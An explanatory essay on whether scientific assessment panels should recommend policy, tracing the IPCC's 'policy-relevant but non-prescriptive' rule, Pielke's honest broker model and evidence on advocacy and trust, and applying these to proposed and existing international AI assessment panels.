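# An IPCC for AI: Should Scientific Panels Recommend Policy?

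## How the IPCC informs policy without prescribing it

A scientific assessment is a report in which experts judge what existing research shows, without doing new research. Governments commission assessments when a decision depends on technical questions that officials cannot settle on their own. The experts usually have opinions about the decision too, and people have long disagreed about whether a scientific panel should recommend policy or only report the evidence. The disagreement now extends to artificial intelligence (AI). In 2023 several authors proposed an international panel on AI, and two bodies now assess the technology for governments. The usual model for such a panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose rule is that its reports should be relevant to policy but should not prescribe it.

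The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988. Its members are 195 states, and "the panel" strictly means their representatives meeting in plenary. Scientists write the reports without pay, in three working groups. Working Group I covers the physical science of the climate, Working Group II the impacts of climate change and adaptation to them, and Working Group III mitigation, which means cutting greenhouse gas emissions or removing the gases from the air. Each group produces one long report per cycle. The sixth cycle ran from 2015 to 2023, and the seventh is under way.

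### One assessment from outline to approval

The IPCC (2013) sets out the procedure in an appendix to its *Principles Governing IPCC Work*. The April 2022 mitigation report shows how long the procedure takes.

Work on a report begins with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline. Governments then decide in plenary whether they want the report, and agree on its outline, schedule and budget. For the sixth cycle, they agreed on the outlines in September 2017, according to the climate news site Carbon Brief's *In-depth Q&A*. The chapter *Governmental Approval* recounts that, even at this stage, oil-producing countries have sometimes opposed the term "fossil fuel".

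Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors, but the bureau of each working group, a small elected body, chooses them. It must seek a range of scientific views, a balance of regions and of men and women, and a mix of experienced authors and newcomers. The IPCC opened nominations for the mitigation report on 15 September 2017, and the bureaus met to select authors at the end of January 2018. They invited 278 experts from 65 countries.

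The authors write a first draft from published research, most of it peer-reviewed. Where researchers disagree and each view has significant support, the authors must describe the views and the arguments for them. They also rate their confidence in their findings on a standard scale. Other experts comment on this draft. Governments join the experts in reviewing the second draft and get at least eight weeks to comment. Review editors, normally two to four per chapter, check that the authors have properly considered each substantive comment. Leclerc explains in *Procedures* that the IPCC created this role after American critics alleged that authors had suppressed sceptical views in the second assessment.

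The mitigation report's authors assessed over 18,000 publications and dealt with over 59,000 comments, according to the UNFCCC, the secretariat of the UN climate convention. The 2021 physical science report runs to some 2,500 pages, and its 234 authors drew on 14,000 publications. By the IPCC's count, 1,891 individual experts reviewed it, but only 47 governments did, about a quarter of the membership.

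Few ministers will read 2,500 pages, so in the last stage governments approve a Summary for Policymakers of about 30 pages, line by line and with authors present. Jim Skea, who chairs the IPCC, told Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy that "every single word is signed off by consensus". Governments "accept" the chapters as a whole, and the cover must state that the report is "not approved in detail". Authors may still change an accepted chapter to match the approved summary. The approval session for the mitigation report ended on 4 April 2022, four and a half years after governments had agreed the outline.

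### What the rule permits

The IPCC (2013) sets out the non-prescription rule in the second paragraph of its Principles: "IPCC reports should be neutral with respect to policy". It adds that reports may need to deal objectively with factors "relevant to the application of particular policies". The sentence before the rule lists "options for adaptation and mitigation" among the things the panel is to assess. An IPCC report may therefore compare a carbon tax with a ban on new coal plants, estimate what each would cost and how much carbon each would save, and describe where each has worked, but it must not recommend the tax. The word "prescriptive" comes from the IPCC's description of its own work as "never policy-prescriptive". It does not appear in the Principles, which offer no test for where assessing an option ends and prescribing it begins.

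The rule is easier to apply if statements are sorted into three kinds. A descriptive statement is about what is the case, for example that human activity has warmed the planet. A conditional statement is about what a goal would require. In a well-known example, the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* on mitigation reports that global carbon dioxide emissions reach net zero in the early 2050s in modelled pathways that limit warming to 1.5 °C with little or no overshoot. A prescriptive statement is about what should be done, for example that governments should hold warming to 1.5 °C, or that they should close their coal plants to do so.

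The IPCC's rule excludes only prescriptive statements, so its reports can still state what a goal would require. But a government already committed to 1.5 °C can easily read "the goal requires this" as "do this." Someone also has to choose which goal to analyze, and the answer depends on which technologies and policies the models include.

IPCC authors use conditional statements deliberately. *Science for transformative change* (2024), a study from Örebro University in Sweden, draws on interviews with 18 of them in 2020. All 18 accepted the line between relevance and prescription, and all thought that the IPCC had largely kept to it. Their methods include starting from goals that governments have already adopted, such as those of the 2015 Paris Agreement, and framing the problem in ways that politicians already use. They also write about options and consequences but avoid the subject of responsibility.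 The unanimous answers may make the IPCC look somewhat better than it is, since only 18 of about 60 invited experts took part, and only three of those 18 came from the Global South.

The IPCC's silence about responsibility goes further than its neutrality clause requires. At the press conference for the mitigation report, reporters asked which political players had been the main obstacles to climate action. A co-chair answered "we're trained to deflect questions like that", according to Resilience's *Climate Action Epistemology Part 5* (2023). The clause doesn't forbid an answer, because who emits how much and who has lobbied against which law are descriptive questions. The Örebro study attributes the habit to strategy, which is plausible because the IPCC's members include the countries that an answer would name.

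### Where the rule came from

The rule came from a dispute over where governments should negotiate. Before the IPCC, there was a group of six expert advisers, whom one observer likened to private consultants. Many developing countries distrusted assessments that their own scientists and officials had not helped produce, as Skodvin recounts in *Origin and Design*. The US government, whose agencies disagreed about the climate threat, probably hoped that an intergovernmental body would give it more control over any discussion of regulation. Both concerns were reasons to create a panel of governments.

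In 1988 no other political forum existed for climate policy, so political debate took place in the IPCC as well. During the first cycle, from 1988 to 1990, Working Group III was called "Response Strategies" and had a US chair. Its members debated what governments should do, including the legal questions. The United States reportedly used the chair to argue that its domestic efforts were working and that nothing more was urgently needed. Several developing countries objected to mixing science with bargaining. Most participants came from rich countries, and the objectors did not want climate policy to be shaped in a body where they had so few representatives. In 1990 negotiation moved to a separate UN committee, which drafted the UN climate convention. Working Group III returned in 1995 with a less contentious subject, the economic and social dimensions of climate change.

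The panel adopted its first Principles in 1991, just after this separation; the present text dates from 1998, with later amendments. The division between assessing and deciding was thus in large part a political settlement, and it suited the countries with the fewest scientists taking part. Skodvin also sees some merit in the earlier arrangement, because the bargaining took place in the old Working Group III, which let the other two groups concentrate on the science at a time when political pressure might have seriously damaged them.

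### Burning embers and bioenergy

The climate convention aims to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate but does not define the term. Authors in Working Group II drew a chart for the third assessment report, in 2001, to help governments decide what counts as dangerous. The chart, known as "burning embers" for its coloured bars, shows different kinds of harm setting in as the temperature rises. The colours blur into each other because the estimates are uncertain and rest partly on the authors' judgement. The authors wanted to provide the evidence and let governments decide what was dangerous.

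Reviewers disagreed about whether the chart informed policy without prescribing it. One reviewer for the US government thought that even implying science could inform a judgement of danger came close to prescribing policy. Others found the chart too mild. When the chapter returned in the fourth assessment, a US reviewer judged it so normative that it was almost "theological", while a German reviewer wanted it to engage much more with 2 °C, which was then emerging in politics as a possible limit. A version drafted for the fifth assessment did take up both 1.5 °C and 2 °C. At the 2014 plenary, Britain, supported by Slovenia, proposed removing all the dotted lines from the figure so that it would appear scientifically neutral.

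The difference between conditional and prescriptive statements accounts for part of this. Once governments have chosen 2 °C as a limit, a description of the risks at 2 °C is conditional on their choice. An official chart that singles out 2 °C before they have chosen it influences the choice. But this does not explain the British proposal, which concerned how the chart would look and came after governments had adopted 2 °C. Sociologists who study the IPCC conclude that there is no fixed boundary, because countries disagree about where science stops, and that authors and governments have to negotiate it again for each report. That seems right for a chart about danger, but it is less convincing for a plain "governments should", which everyone involved would recognise as a prescription.

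The dispute over bioenergy is harder to resolve, because nobody recommended anything. Working Group III relies on integrated assessment models, which combine a simplified climate with a simplified economy and typically search for the cheapest way to reach a temperature goal. Many of the pathways in the fifth assessment relied on bioenergy with carbon capture and storage, which means growing plants that take up carbon dioxide, burning them for energy, capturing the gas at the chimney and storing it underground. In theory this removes carbon from the air, so emissions in a model can stay higher for some decades and the excess can be removed later. Nobody had shown that it would work at anything near the scale in the models.

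Each pathway is formally a conditional statement, but critics such as Oliver Geden and Kevin Anderson argued in 2015 that modellers were telling policymakers what they wanted to hear, namely that the targets remained within reach despite years of weak action. Other scholars feared that the pathways would be self-fulfilling. If an authoritative report includes a technology in a pathway, governments may plan for and fund it, whether or not their citizens have agreed. In 2021 Beck and Oomen called the IPCC a "corridor-maker", a play on the more flattering idea of its authors as map-makers who show governments the possible routes.

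Since 2015 the technology has appeared in national scenarios, including those of National Grid in Britain. This fits the critics' account without proving it. The Paris Agreement dates from the same year, and its goals are very hard to meet without removing some carbon, so governments might have turned to bioenergy anyway. Including the technology was also arguably consistent with the rule, since leaving it out would have narrowed the options.

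The complaint about what the models leave out is harder to answer. Pollitt and colleagues argue in a 2024 paper, summarized in New Economic Thinking's *The Role of the IPCC in Assessing Actionable Evidence for Climate Policymaking*, that nearly all the models behind the IPCC's scenarios treat a single global carbon price as the efficient solution and every departure from it as a loss. The IPCC has thus ended up prescribing a carbon price while trying not to prescribe policy. These researchers have a rival model to promote, but their point about assumptions holds without it, and others, including the US political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., have asked for assessments that look beyond what is feasible in such models.

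### The 2023 call for the right to prescribe

In December 2023, during the COP28 climate summit, the *Guardian* reported that five lead authors of IPCC reports wanted the right to prescribe policy and to oversee how governments carry it out. Salon's *Climate scientists need power to prescribe climate policies* (2023) quotes two of them. Sonia Seneviratne, a vice-chair of the IPCC, said that as the climate worsens, it is increasingly hard to be relevant to policy "without being prescriptive". Gert-Jan Nabuurs, who had been a coordinating lead author of three reports, complained that "we can't make hard statements on what should be done" and that countries were exerting more and more influence.

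Seneviratne and Nabuurs were asking for slightly different things. Seneviratne wanted to tell policymakers that, if they mean to reach the aim they have set, "certain policies need to be implemented". On a plain reading, the neutrality clause already allows this conditional statement, provided the evidence shows no other way to reach the aim. In mitigation there are often several ways. A government can cut the same emissions with taxes, bans or subsidies, and one social scientist in the Örebro interviews pointed out that policies which work in one place fail in another. Nabuurs wanted to write a statement containing "should", and the IPCC would have to change its rule to allow that.

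The main argument against a change is that the panel would lose the trust it needs to be useful. In E&E News' *The IPCC said humans cause climate change*, Michael Oppenheimer, a Princeton geoscientist and long-time IPCC author, credits the panel with winning the trust of "all governments", which could then negotiate with each other on the basis of the science. Those governments would also have to approve any recommendations line by line. Half a year before the call, a co-chair of Working Group III explained in World Economic Forum's *Top climate change scientist explains how to 'get the work done'* (2023) why approval is difficult. Officials know a great deal about mitigation, and they know that the wording they accept will constrain them in later negotiations, so the co-chairs have to guard against attempts to skew the text towards national interests. Governments would have more reason to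 attempt this if the text contained recommendations.

Another objection is democratic. Climate policies burden some people to spare others, and voters can dismiss a government that gets the balance wrong but not an IPCC author. The Federalist, a conservative US magazine, published a hostile version of this argument within days, in the opinion piece *U.N. Climate Scientists Want Your Government To Answer To Them* (2023). Its writer opposed cutting fossil fuels anyway, so the piece is poor evidence of how many supporters a prescriptive IPCC would lose.

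Although the IPCC avoids prescribing policy, it has not kept the support of every government. On 7 January 2026 the United States announced that it was leaving the IPCC, one of 66 international organisations listed in the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations* (2026).

The rule remained in place after the call. In September 2025, *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025) still described the IPCC as neutral in principle. The paper, co-written by Geden, the critic of the bioenergy pathways, adds that the panel's practices can amount to "unacknowledged steering" of research and policy. It also predicts that any change to the panel's ground rules will be difficult, because member governments decide by consensus.

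Governments now struggle to agree even on a timetable. In October 2026, in Addis Ababa, they failed for the sixth time to decide when the next reports should appear, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Countries including India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia want the reports on impacts and mitigation to come out after the 2028 "global stocktake", the formal review of progress under the Paris Agreement. Reports that arrive after the review cannot inform it, whether their wording is neutral or prescriptive. A resumed session settled the 2027 budget on 4 December but put off the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

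## Pielke's honest broker and the other roles open to scientists

The IPCC's rule governs what a report may contain. Roger Pielke Jr., then at the University of Colorado, wrote about the experts themselves in *The Honest Broker* (2007). He argued that scientists who get involved in politics can choose between several roles, and that many do damage because they have never considered which one they are playing.

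### Two questions and four roles

Pielke derives the roles from two questions. One is what experts should do in a democracy, and he names two answers after James Madison, the fourth US president, and E. E. Schattschneider, a twentieth-century political scientist. On the Madison view, politics is a contest between interest groups, and experts take part like everyone else, using their knowledge to support a side. On the Schattschneider view, people can choose well only if someone sets out the choices, so experts should clarify the options and leave the decision to others.

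The other question is how science bears on decisions. In the "linear model", people have to agree on the facts before they can agree on a policy, and sometimes the facts determine the policy. In the "stakeholder model", the people who will use the research help shape it, and nobody expects science made for policy to be free of values. Each combination of answers to the two questions corresponds to one of the roles.

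| | Linear model | Stakeholder model |
|---|---|---|
| Madison | Pure scientist | Issue advocate |
| Schattschneider | Science arbiter | Honest broker |

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and politics at Harvard, retells Pielke's illustration of the four roles in her review for American Scientist (2008). A visitor asks where to eat. The pure scientist explains what makes a healthy diet. The science arbiter, like a hotel concierge, answers whatever the visitor asks. The issue advocate steers the visitor to a favourite restaurant, while the honest broker describes all the restaurants and lets the visitor pick.

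In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, a later online introduction to the model, Pielke compares the honest broker to a travel site such as Expedia, which shows customers where they could go but not where they should. He says a broker may also come up with new options. He doubts that pure scientists exist, because whoever pays for research expects it to be useful.

Pielke (2007) does not object to open advocacy. In the book's closing chapter, he calls it a "noble role", though he fears that it is crowding out the honest broker. He objects mainly to a fifth role, stealth issue advocacy, in which experts argue for a policy while claiming only to report the science. *Devaluing Science*, a 2007 review in The New Atlantis by the law professor Jonathan Adler, recounts Pielke's main example. In 2001 the Danish statistician Bjørn Lomborg published *The Skeptical Environmentalist*, which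 disputed the gloomy view of the environment. *Scientific American* responded with a series of attacks headed "Science Defends Itself". Pielke thought that most of the participants were fighting about environmental policy, and that a truthful heading would have announced one political perspective defending itself against another, though with much less authority.

### When each role fits

Pielke asks readers to imagine being in an auditorium with fifty other people when someone shouts that a tornado is coming. Everyone wants to survive, so the group only needs to know when the tornado will arrive and how hard it will hit. He then asks readers to imagine the same group deciding whether their community should permit abortion. Medical facts are relevant to that decision, but no amount of research will make the two sides agree.

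Pielke's rule for choosing a role follows from this contrast. Where people share the relevant values and uncertainty is low, experts can keep to the facts, as pure scientists if no decision depends on their work and as science arbiters if one does. Where either condition fails, facts alone won't settle the dispute, and experts who want to help must either argue for one option or lay out the options. If scientists treat an abortion-type dispute as if it were a tornado, the opponents carry on their quarrel about values as a quarrel about data, and people start to see the data as partisan.

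Pielke thinks committees make better brokers and arbiters than individuals. On most policy questions, no one person knows everything relevant, and everyone has biases that make some options hard to see. Committee members can correct each other, and policymakers are more likely to listen to a well-connected official body. His model is an institution like the US National Academies. He concedes that brokers are sometimes unnecessary, because advocacy groups may together already cover the whole range of options.

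### One finding about AI, written five ways

Suppose researchers have established that tests before release do not reliably predict how AI systems behave in use. The table illustrates how the roles differ, with invented examples of what an expert in each role might write about this finding.

| Role | Text |
|---|---|
| Pure scientist | In a journal: "Results from tests before release were a poor guide to the behaviour of the same systems in use." |
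| Science arbiter | To a minister who has asked whether a system that passes its tests will behave the same way in use: "Not necessarily. Tests before release do not reliably predict behaviour in use." |
| Issue advocate | "Tests before release do not reliably predict behaviour in use. I consider this risk too high, and the government should make developers release new systems in stages." |
| Honest broker | "Tests before release do not reliably predict behaviour in use. The government could accept this risk, pay for better tests, require release in stages, require reports of incidents after release, or forbid release until the tests improve. Release in stages would expose fewer people to an early failure but would delay the benefits for everyone else. Incident reports would cost less but would arrive after the harm." |
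| Stealth issue advocate | "Tests before release do not reliably predict behaviour in use. The science therefore shows that developers must release new systems in stages." |

The open advocate and the stealth advocate want the same policy, but only the open advocate says that it rests on a judgement about how much risk is too much. A reader who accepts more risk can then reject the policy without disputing the finding. If the stealth advocate leaves that judgement out, the same reader seems to be disputing the science.

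Neither the arbiter nor the broker tells a minister what to do, so both roles comply with the IPCC's rule against prescribing policy. A panel that adopts this rule still has to decide whether to discuss policy options at all. The IPCC plays both roles. Working Group I mostly arbitrates questions about the physical climate, while Working Group III is supposed to compare ways of cutting emissions.

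By Pielke's rule, the AI finding calls for a broker or an open advocate, because people disagree about how large the risks are and how much risk to accept. The arbiter's answer is accurate but easy to misuse. Opponents of compulsory testing can quote it to argue that tests waste money, and supporters of a ban can quote it to argue that no system is safe to release.

### The charge against the IPCC

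Pielke accuses the IPCC of stealth advocacy. Bruce Smith explains the charge in *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, his 2008 review of Pielke's book for Issues in Science and Technology. According to Smith, Pielke objects that the panel slips assumptions favouring particular policies into its analysis while pretending to offer only scientific observations. Smith thinks this is fair, but notes that Pielke's own safeguard against stealth advocacy is a broadly based committee, and asks, "isn't this exactly what the IPCC is?" He also finds Pielke's categories hard to apply, because the IPCC might be aiming to be an honest broker and slipping into advocacy by mistake, or it might be playing several roles at once.

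The IPCC is still open to criticism on Smith's question, because a committee has to be broad in the respect that matters to the dispute. Its authors come from dozens of countries, but the modellers behind the mitigation pathways share many economic assumptions. The whole panel is also hard to classify, but that problem is less serious because one can classify its statements instead.

Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired Working Group III for the fifth assessment, and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch offer a partial defence in *Cartography of pathways* (2015). They accept that researchers can become stealth advocates unintentionally if one-sided value assumptions stay hidden in their reports. But they point out that the group's 2014 report compared several levels of ambition for cutting emissions without recommending one, and included a chapter on ethics. A 2011 special report had already set out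 rival accounts of the future of bioenergy. These are real steps towards brokering, although Edenhofer was assessing his own work and the 2014 report also contained the disputed bioenergy pathways.

### Objections to the model

In the most searching review, Jasanoff argues that the line between tornado politics and abortion politics moves as knowledge grows. People once regarded burning a lot of fuel as a lifestyle choice, but because of climate science, many now want to restrict it. Pielke could answer that his rule applies to an issue as it stands today, but the parties to a dispute often disagree about how it stands. Someone who expects advanced AI to kill everyone within a few years sees the issue as tornado politics, and will think an expert who calmly lists options is failing in an obvious duty.

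She also denies that widening the range of options always serves the public. When a conflict over values has become intractable, she argues, experts may do more good by narrowing the range. Her example is the Warnock report of 1984, which led Britain to allow research on human embryos only up to the fourteenth day, a limit that both scientists and the public could accept. The example supports expert recommendations better than it counts against Pielke. The Warnock committee, chaired by a philosopher, openly did what an issue advocate does, but the British government had asked it to recommend a policy, a mandate that the IPCC lacks.

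Adler objects that Pielke attributes too much to the choices of individual scientists. Under the US Clean Air Act, once the Environmental Protection Agency finds that a pollutant endangers public health, it has to regulate, even if the prescribed measures suit the problem badly. In the 1970s the agency had to spend effort on lead from smelters, although petrol was known to be the main source of danger. Under such a law, a science arbiter's factual answer determines the policy, so interest groups will fight over that answer whichever role scientists choose.

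Another objection is that the choice of which options to list can influence the decision. A travel site doesn't include staying at home, and the order of its results influences what people book. The broker's text in the table lists five options on AI testing and leaves out others, such as making developers pay for any harm their systems cause. No list can be complete, and whoever draws it up decides what counts as a serious possibility. Schattschneider wrote that the "definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". This is awkward for a model that puts the honest broker on Schattschneider's side of the grid.

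Charles Lindblom, a political scientist at Yale, rejected the idea of a neutral analyst. He held that no expert has the time, information or value-free viewpoint to work out what is best for the public, and that all analysis serves some group. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* (Dotson, 2022) revives his alternative, the "thoughtful partisan", who admits whose interests they serve, as an issue advocate does, but tries to help opposing groups find something they can both accept. For example, a state institute in Massachusetts works with companies that pay fees for using toxic chemicals. Its scientists look for affordable substitutes and help the companies adopt them, without first having to prove how dangerous each chemical is. Some companies that might have fought regulation now support safer chemicals.

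This approach suits an institute that works with particular companies better than it suits a panel that needs the confidence of every government. Dotson also grants that such partisan science tends to produce small steps. The example is closer to Pielke's scheme than it may seem, since an honest broker may also propose options that nobody had considered. The Massachusetts scientists went further by helping the companies adopt those options.

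### Maps that show the values

Edenhofer and Kowarsch want experts to keep the honest broker's restraint, but they reject the idea that experts can set values aside. They argue that even the vocabulary of assessments carries values, since "risk", "efficiency" and "vulnerability" are both descriptions and judgements. They want assessors to act as map-makers who show policymakers several routes, along with the value judgements and uncertainties behind each one.

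Their model draws on the American philosopher John Dewey, who thought that goals and means depend on each other. Suppose a government wants to limit warming to 2 °C at the lowest cost and chooses carbon taxes and subsidies for renewable energy. Much of the new energy may come from crops. Clearing land for them may release carbon, and competition for farmland may raise food prices. The government then discovers that it also cares about food security, and may change the means or even relax the 2 °C goal.

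Under this plan, an assessment has three stages. Researchers first frame the problem with the people it affects. They then explore several combinations of goals and means, including their side effects, and after a government has acted, they examine what happened. The authors should agree on how well each combination has been analyzed, but not on which is best. In climate policy, they might describe the world at 1.5 °C, 2 °C and 3.5 °C of warming and leave the choice of limit to politics. Edenhofer and Kowarsch say that this approach goes beyond Pielke's honest broker because the consequences of each policy feed back into the discussion of goals.

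Maps leave things out too. Edenhofer and Kowarsch, who themselves quote Schattschneider's remark about power, admit that assessors can explore only a few of the possible routes and may choose them in a biased way. They propose involving policymakers and other interested groups in the selection and including routes that reflect opposing political views. This would help against bias among modellers but do less against bias from governments. Edenhofer and Kowarsch note that many governments do not want anyone to evaluate their policies critically, and a say in the selection would give those governments a chance to keep unwelcome routes off the map. The advantage over the honest broker is therefore modest but practical. If assessors state the assumptions behind a map, a critic can find what is missing and explain why it matters.

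### Does advocacy cost scientists trust?

Much of the case against prescription assumes that scientists lose trust when they advocate policies. John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested this in the summer of 2014 and published the results in 2017. They surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,235 Americans, according to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*. A co-author explains in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* that each participant read a biography of a fictional scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and a single Facebook post by him. The six versions of the post ranged from a plain report that carbon dioxide had passed 400 parts per million to calls for specific measures, such as limits on emissions from coal plants.

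Wilson lost credibility only when he called for more nuclear power plants, and then only slightly, according to Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*. The researchers suspected that which policy he advocated mattered more than whether he advocated one. Beall, Myers and colleagues followed up in *Controversy matters* by comparing plain information with uncontroversial and controversial proposals on flu, marijuana, climate change and severe weather. Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, say both experiments suggest that scientists lose credibility only if they back a very specific or highly controversial policy.

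Van Sebille and colleagues ran a newer experiment using Pielke's categories. In January 2025 they gave each of 996 Dutch adults one of two texts about replacing garden tiles with plants. In one, an invented professor gave only the facts, as a science arbiter would. In the other, the same professor told readers to get rid of their tiles and mentioned having done so at home. The researchers had predicted no difference in credibility, but readers found the advocate more credible overall, mainly because he seemed to care more about society. His readers did not feel more called to act, however. Hardly anyone objects to plants in gardens, so the result is weak evidence about contested policies.

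Surveys also find wide tolerance of advocacy. For *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. Only 23 per cent disagreed that scientists should actively advocate for specific policies. About a quarter typically took no side on such questions, which leaves roughly half in favour. Right-leaning and conservative respondents were less keen on scientists' involvement in policymaking. The survey was almost entirely online and probably overrepresented educated people in some countries. It also measured general approval of advocacy, and people may react differently when a scientist advocates something they dislike.

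The results are mixed. An experiment by Palm, Bolsen and Kingsland (2020), cited in *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists*, found that people trusted climate scientists less after reading that individuals or governments needed to change what they do.

The IPCC is an institution, and the evidence on institutions is less reassuring than these studies of individual scientists or scientists in general. Pielke's *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions* reviews experiments on scientific journals that endorsed candidates for US president. In a 2023 study, Trump supporters who learned that *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden trusted the journal much less and asked for less of its information on COVID-19. In three later experiments with 6,281 participants, covering the 2020 and 2024 elections, reading the endorsements lowered trust in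 science among conservatives and moderates but did not significantly change it among liberals. Endorsing a candidate is far more partisan than recommending a carbon tax, so these results probably overstate how much trust a panel would lose by recommending policies. But they suggest that the loss would be concentrated among people who already disagree with the recommendation.

Pielke also gives an example of an institution that lost its usefulness without taking a position. Frank Press, who led the US National Academy of Sciences in the 1980s, told him that the academy never studied President Reagan's planned missile defence system because roughly 60 per cent of its members had signed a petition against it. Press believed politicians would dismiss any report, however balanced the committee behind it.

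After errors in the IPCC's fourth assessment, including one about how fast Himalayan glaciers were melting, became a scandal, the UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the panel's procedures. The resulting report, *Climate change assessments* (2010), noted that critics had accused IPCC leaders of publicly advocating specific climate policies, and concluded that "straying into advocacy can only hurt IPCC's credibility". It asked for guidelines on who may speak for the panel, and advised leaders to avoid personal opinions when they present the panel's reports.

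The reviewers relied on interviews and a questionnaire rather than experiments, and later research on individual scientists does not support a claim as strong as "can only hurt." Their more specific reason holds up better: audiences may mistake a leader's opinion for the IPCC's official position, however carefully the leader words it. The Pembina Institute's *External review affirms quality of UN-backed climate research, suggests changes*, a response from a Canadian environmental group, agreed that IPCC reports should not recommend policies but welcomed advocacy by the scientists who write them. That division works for most of these scientists, whom the public does not know by name, but much less well for the chair, whom journalists quote more than anyone else on the panel.

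## The 2023 proposals for an AI panel and the bodies that followed

In 2023 three groups of authors proposed an international panel on AI, and all named the IPCC as a model. They borrowed different parts of it, and only one group kept governments as members.

### Three designs

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described four bodies that could help govern the technology. One was a Commission on Frontier AI, where experts would try to agree on the opportunities and risks of the most capable AI systems of the day.

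In October 2023, two weeks before Britain hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt called for an International Panel on AI Safety in an op-ed, *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023). Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. Eight days later, the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, published their design principles for the panel in a summary, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023). Their five co-authors included Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic.

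| | Ho and colleagues | Suleyman and Schmidt | Carnegie summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sits on it | Experts, mostly scientists in the working groups, with broad geographic representation at the top | Computer scientists and other researchers | Experts from companies, universities, governments and civil society |
| What it assesses | Opportunities and risks of advanced AI, and ways to manage them | What AI can do, its risks and impacts, and where it is heading | The same, with a focus on safety and security |
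| Role of governments | Members, but with a buffer between them and the experts | Readers; no diplomats or political appointees in charge | Readers, and a source of some experts |
| What it may say about policy | Might adopt the IPCC's rule | No "policy proposals", but it tracks policy solutions | No authority to make policy; tracks policy solutions; "purely fact-finding" at first |
| Closest of Pielke's roles | Honest broker | Science arbiter, with some brokering | Science arbiter at first, perhaps a broker later |

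Ho and colleagues suggest that the commission could aim to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. But their list of topics includes dangerous uses of AI and "how they ought to be managed". A commission could compare options for managing them, as an honest broker would, but recommending one would be prescribing policy.

Ho and colleagues also doubt that the commission would work. Research on the risks of advanced AI was thin in 2023, and experts disagreed even about whether the technology could cause human extinction. Broad political representation would make the commission more legitimate, but it would also make agreement harder to reach. If governments nominated the experts, as they do for the IPCC, the commission would have no established discipline like climate science to help it resist political pressure. They conclude that less official advisory panels might be better able to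 keep up.

Suleyman and Schmidt thought a panel could avoid conflicts of interest by not doing original research or proposing policy, but they still wanted it to "keep tabs on" policy solutions. These aims are compatible if the panel only records which policies exist and how well they have worked. Even then, it would have to decide which policies count as solutions, and to which problems.

Suleyman and Schmidt describe the IPCC less accurately. They praise it as a body led by researchers rather than diplomats, although governments run it. In effect, they proposed an IPCC without its member states. Such a panel could work faster, and no delegation could weaken its wording, but no government would have endorsed its findings.

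### Designers from the companies

Five of the eleven people who wrote the July paper worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, or for OpenAI as a contractor. Suleyman was running an AI start-up, Inflection, when he wrote the op-ed. The obvious objection is that companies should not help design the body that will assess their products.

Norman Lewis, a writer for the British magazine *spiked*, made a version of this argument within days. In *AI hysteria is out of control*, he argued that a panel would take the debate out of public view and into "the private corridors of Big Tech and government agencies". He wrongly described the proposed panel as a regulator, and his view that AI was a "million miles away" from acting on its own now looks mistaken. Neither mistake affects his point about who would control the discussion. The Carnegie summary, for example, leaves every subject except safety and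 security to other forums. That keeps the work manageable, but it also means the companies would avoid an official assessment of their market power.

The proposals treat independence mainly as keeping politicians out. The Carnegie summary does recommend stable funding and analysis free of "commercial bias". It also recommends that the panel protect companies' intellectual property so that they feel comfortable sharing detailed information. A panel that relies on companies' goodwill for its evidence has a reason not to offend them, and none of the three proposals includes a rule on disclosing financial interests.

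### What governments set up

The governments at Bletchley commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which assesses the risks of general-purpose AI (systems that can perform many kinds of task). Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and one of the eleven who proposed the Commission on Frontier AI. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, but they do not approve the text. The report covers ways to reduce risks but makes no policy recommendations. Its subject and use of experts are close to what Suleyman and Schmidt had asked for.

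The second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (UN AI Panel), is broader. An advisory group to the UN Secretary-General had recommended a scientific panel, according to Minkara (2026) of the UN's information centre in Washington. The UN General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 by adopting resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote. The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They assess existing research on the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI outside the military. They must produce "one annual policy-relevant but non-prescriptive summary report" and may also issue shorter thematic briefs. A June 2025 draft (United Nations, 2025) already contained the words "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

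The resolution states the rule more bluntly than the IPCC's Principles but, unlike them, does not call for an assessment of options. On a narrow reading, that makes the panel a science arbiter, but its co-chairs read the resolution more broadly. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, told reporters that "we give the evidence and the options", according to a UN transcript.

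The UN General Assembly went further than the 2023 proposals on conflicts of interest. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. The Secretary-General proposed the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The United States objected to the selection as "nontransparent", according to the Philippine newspaper Inquirer.

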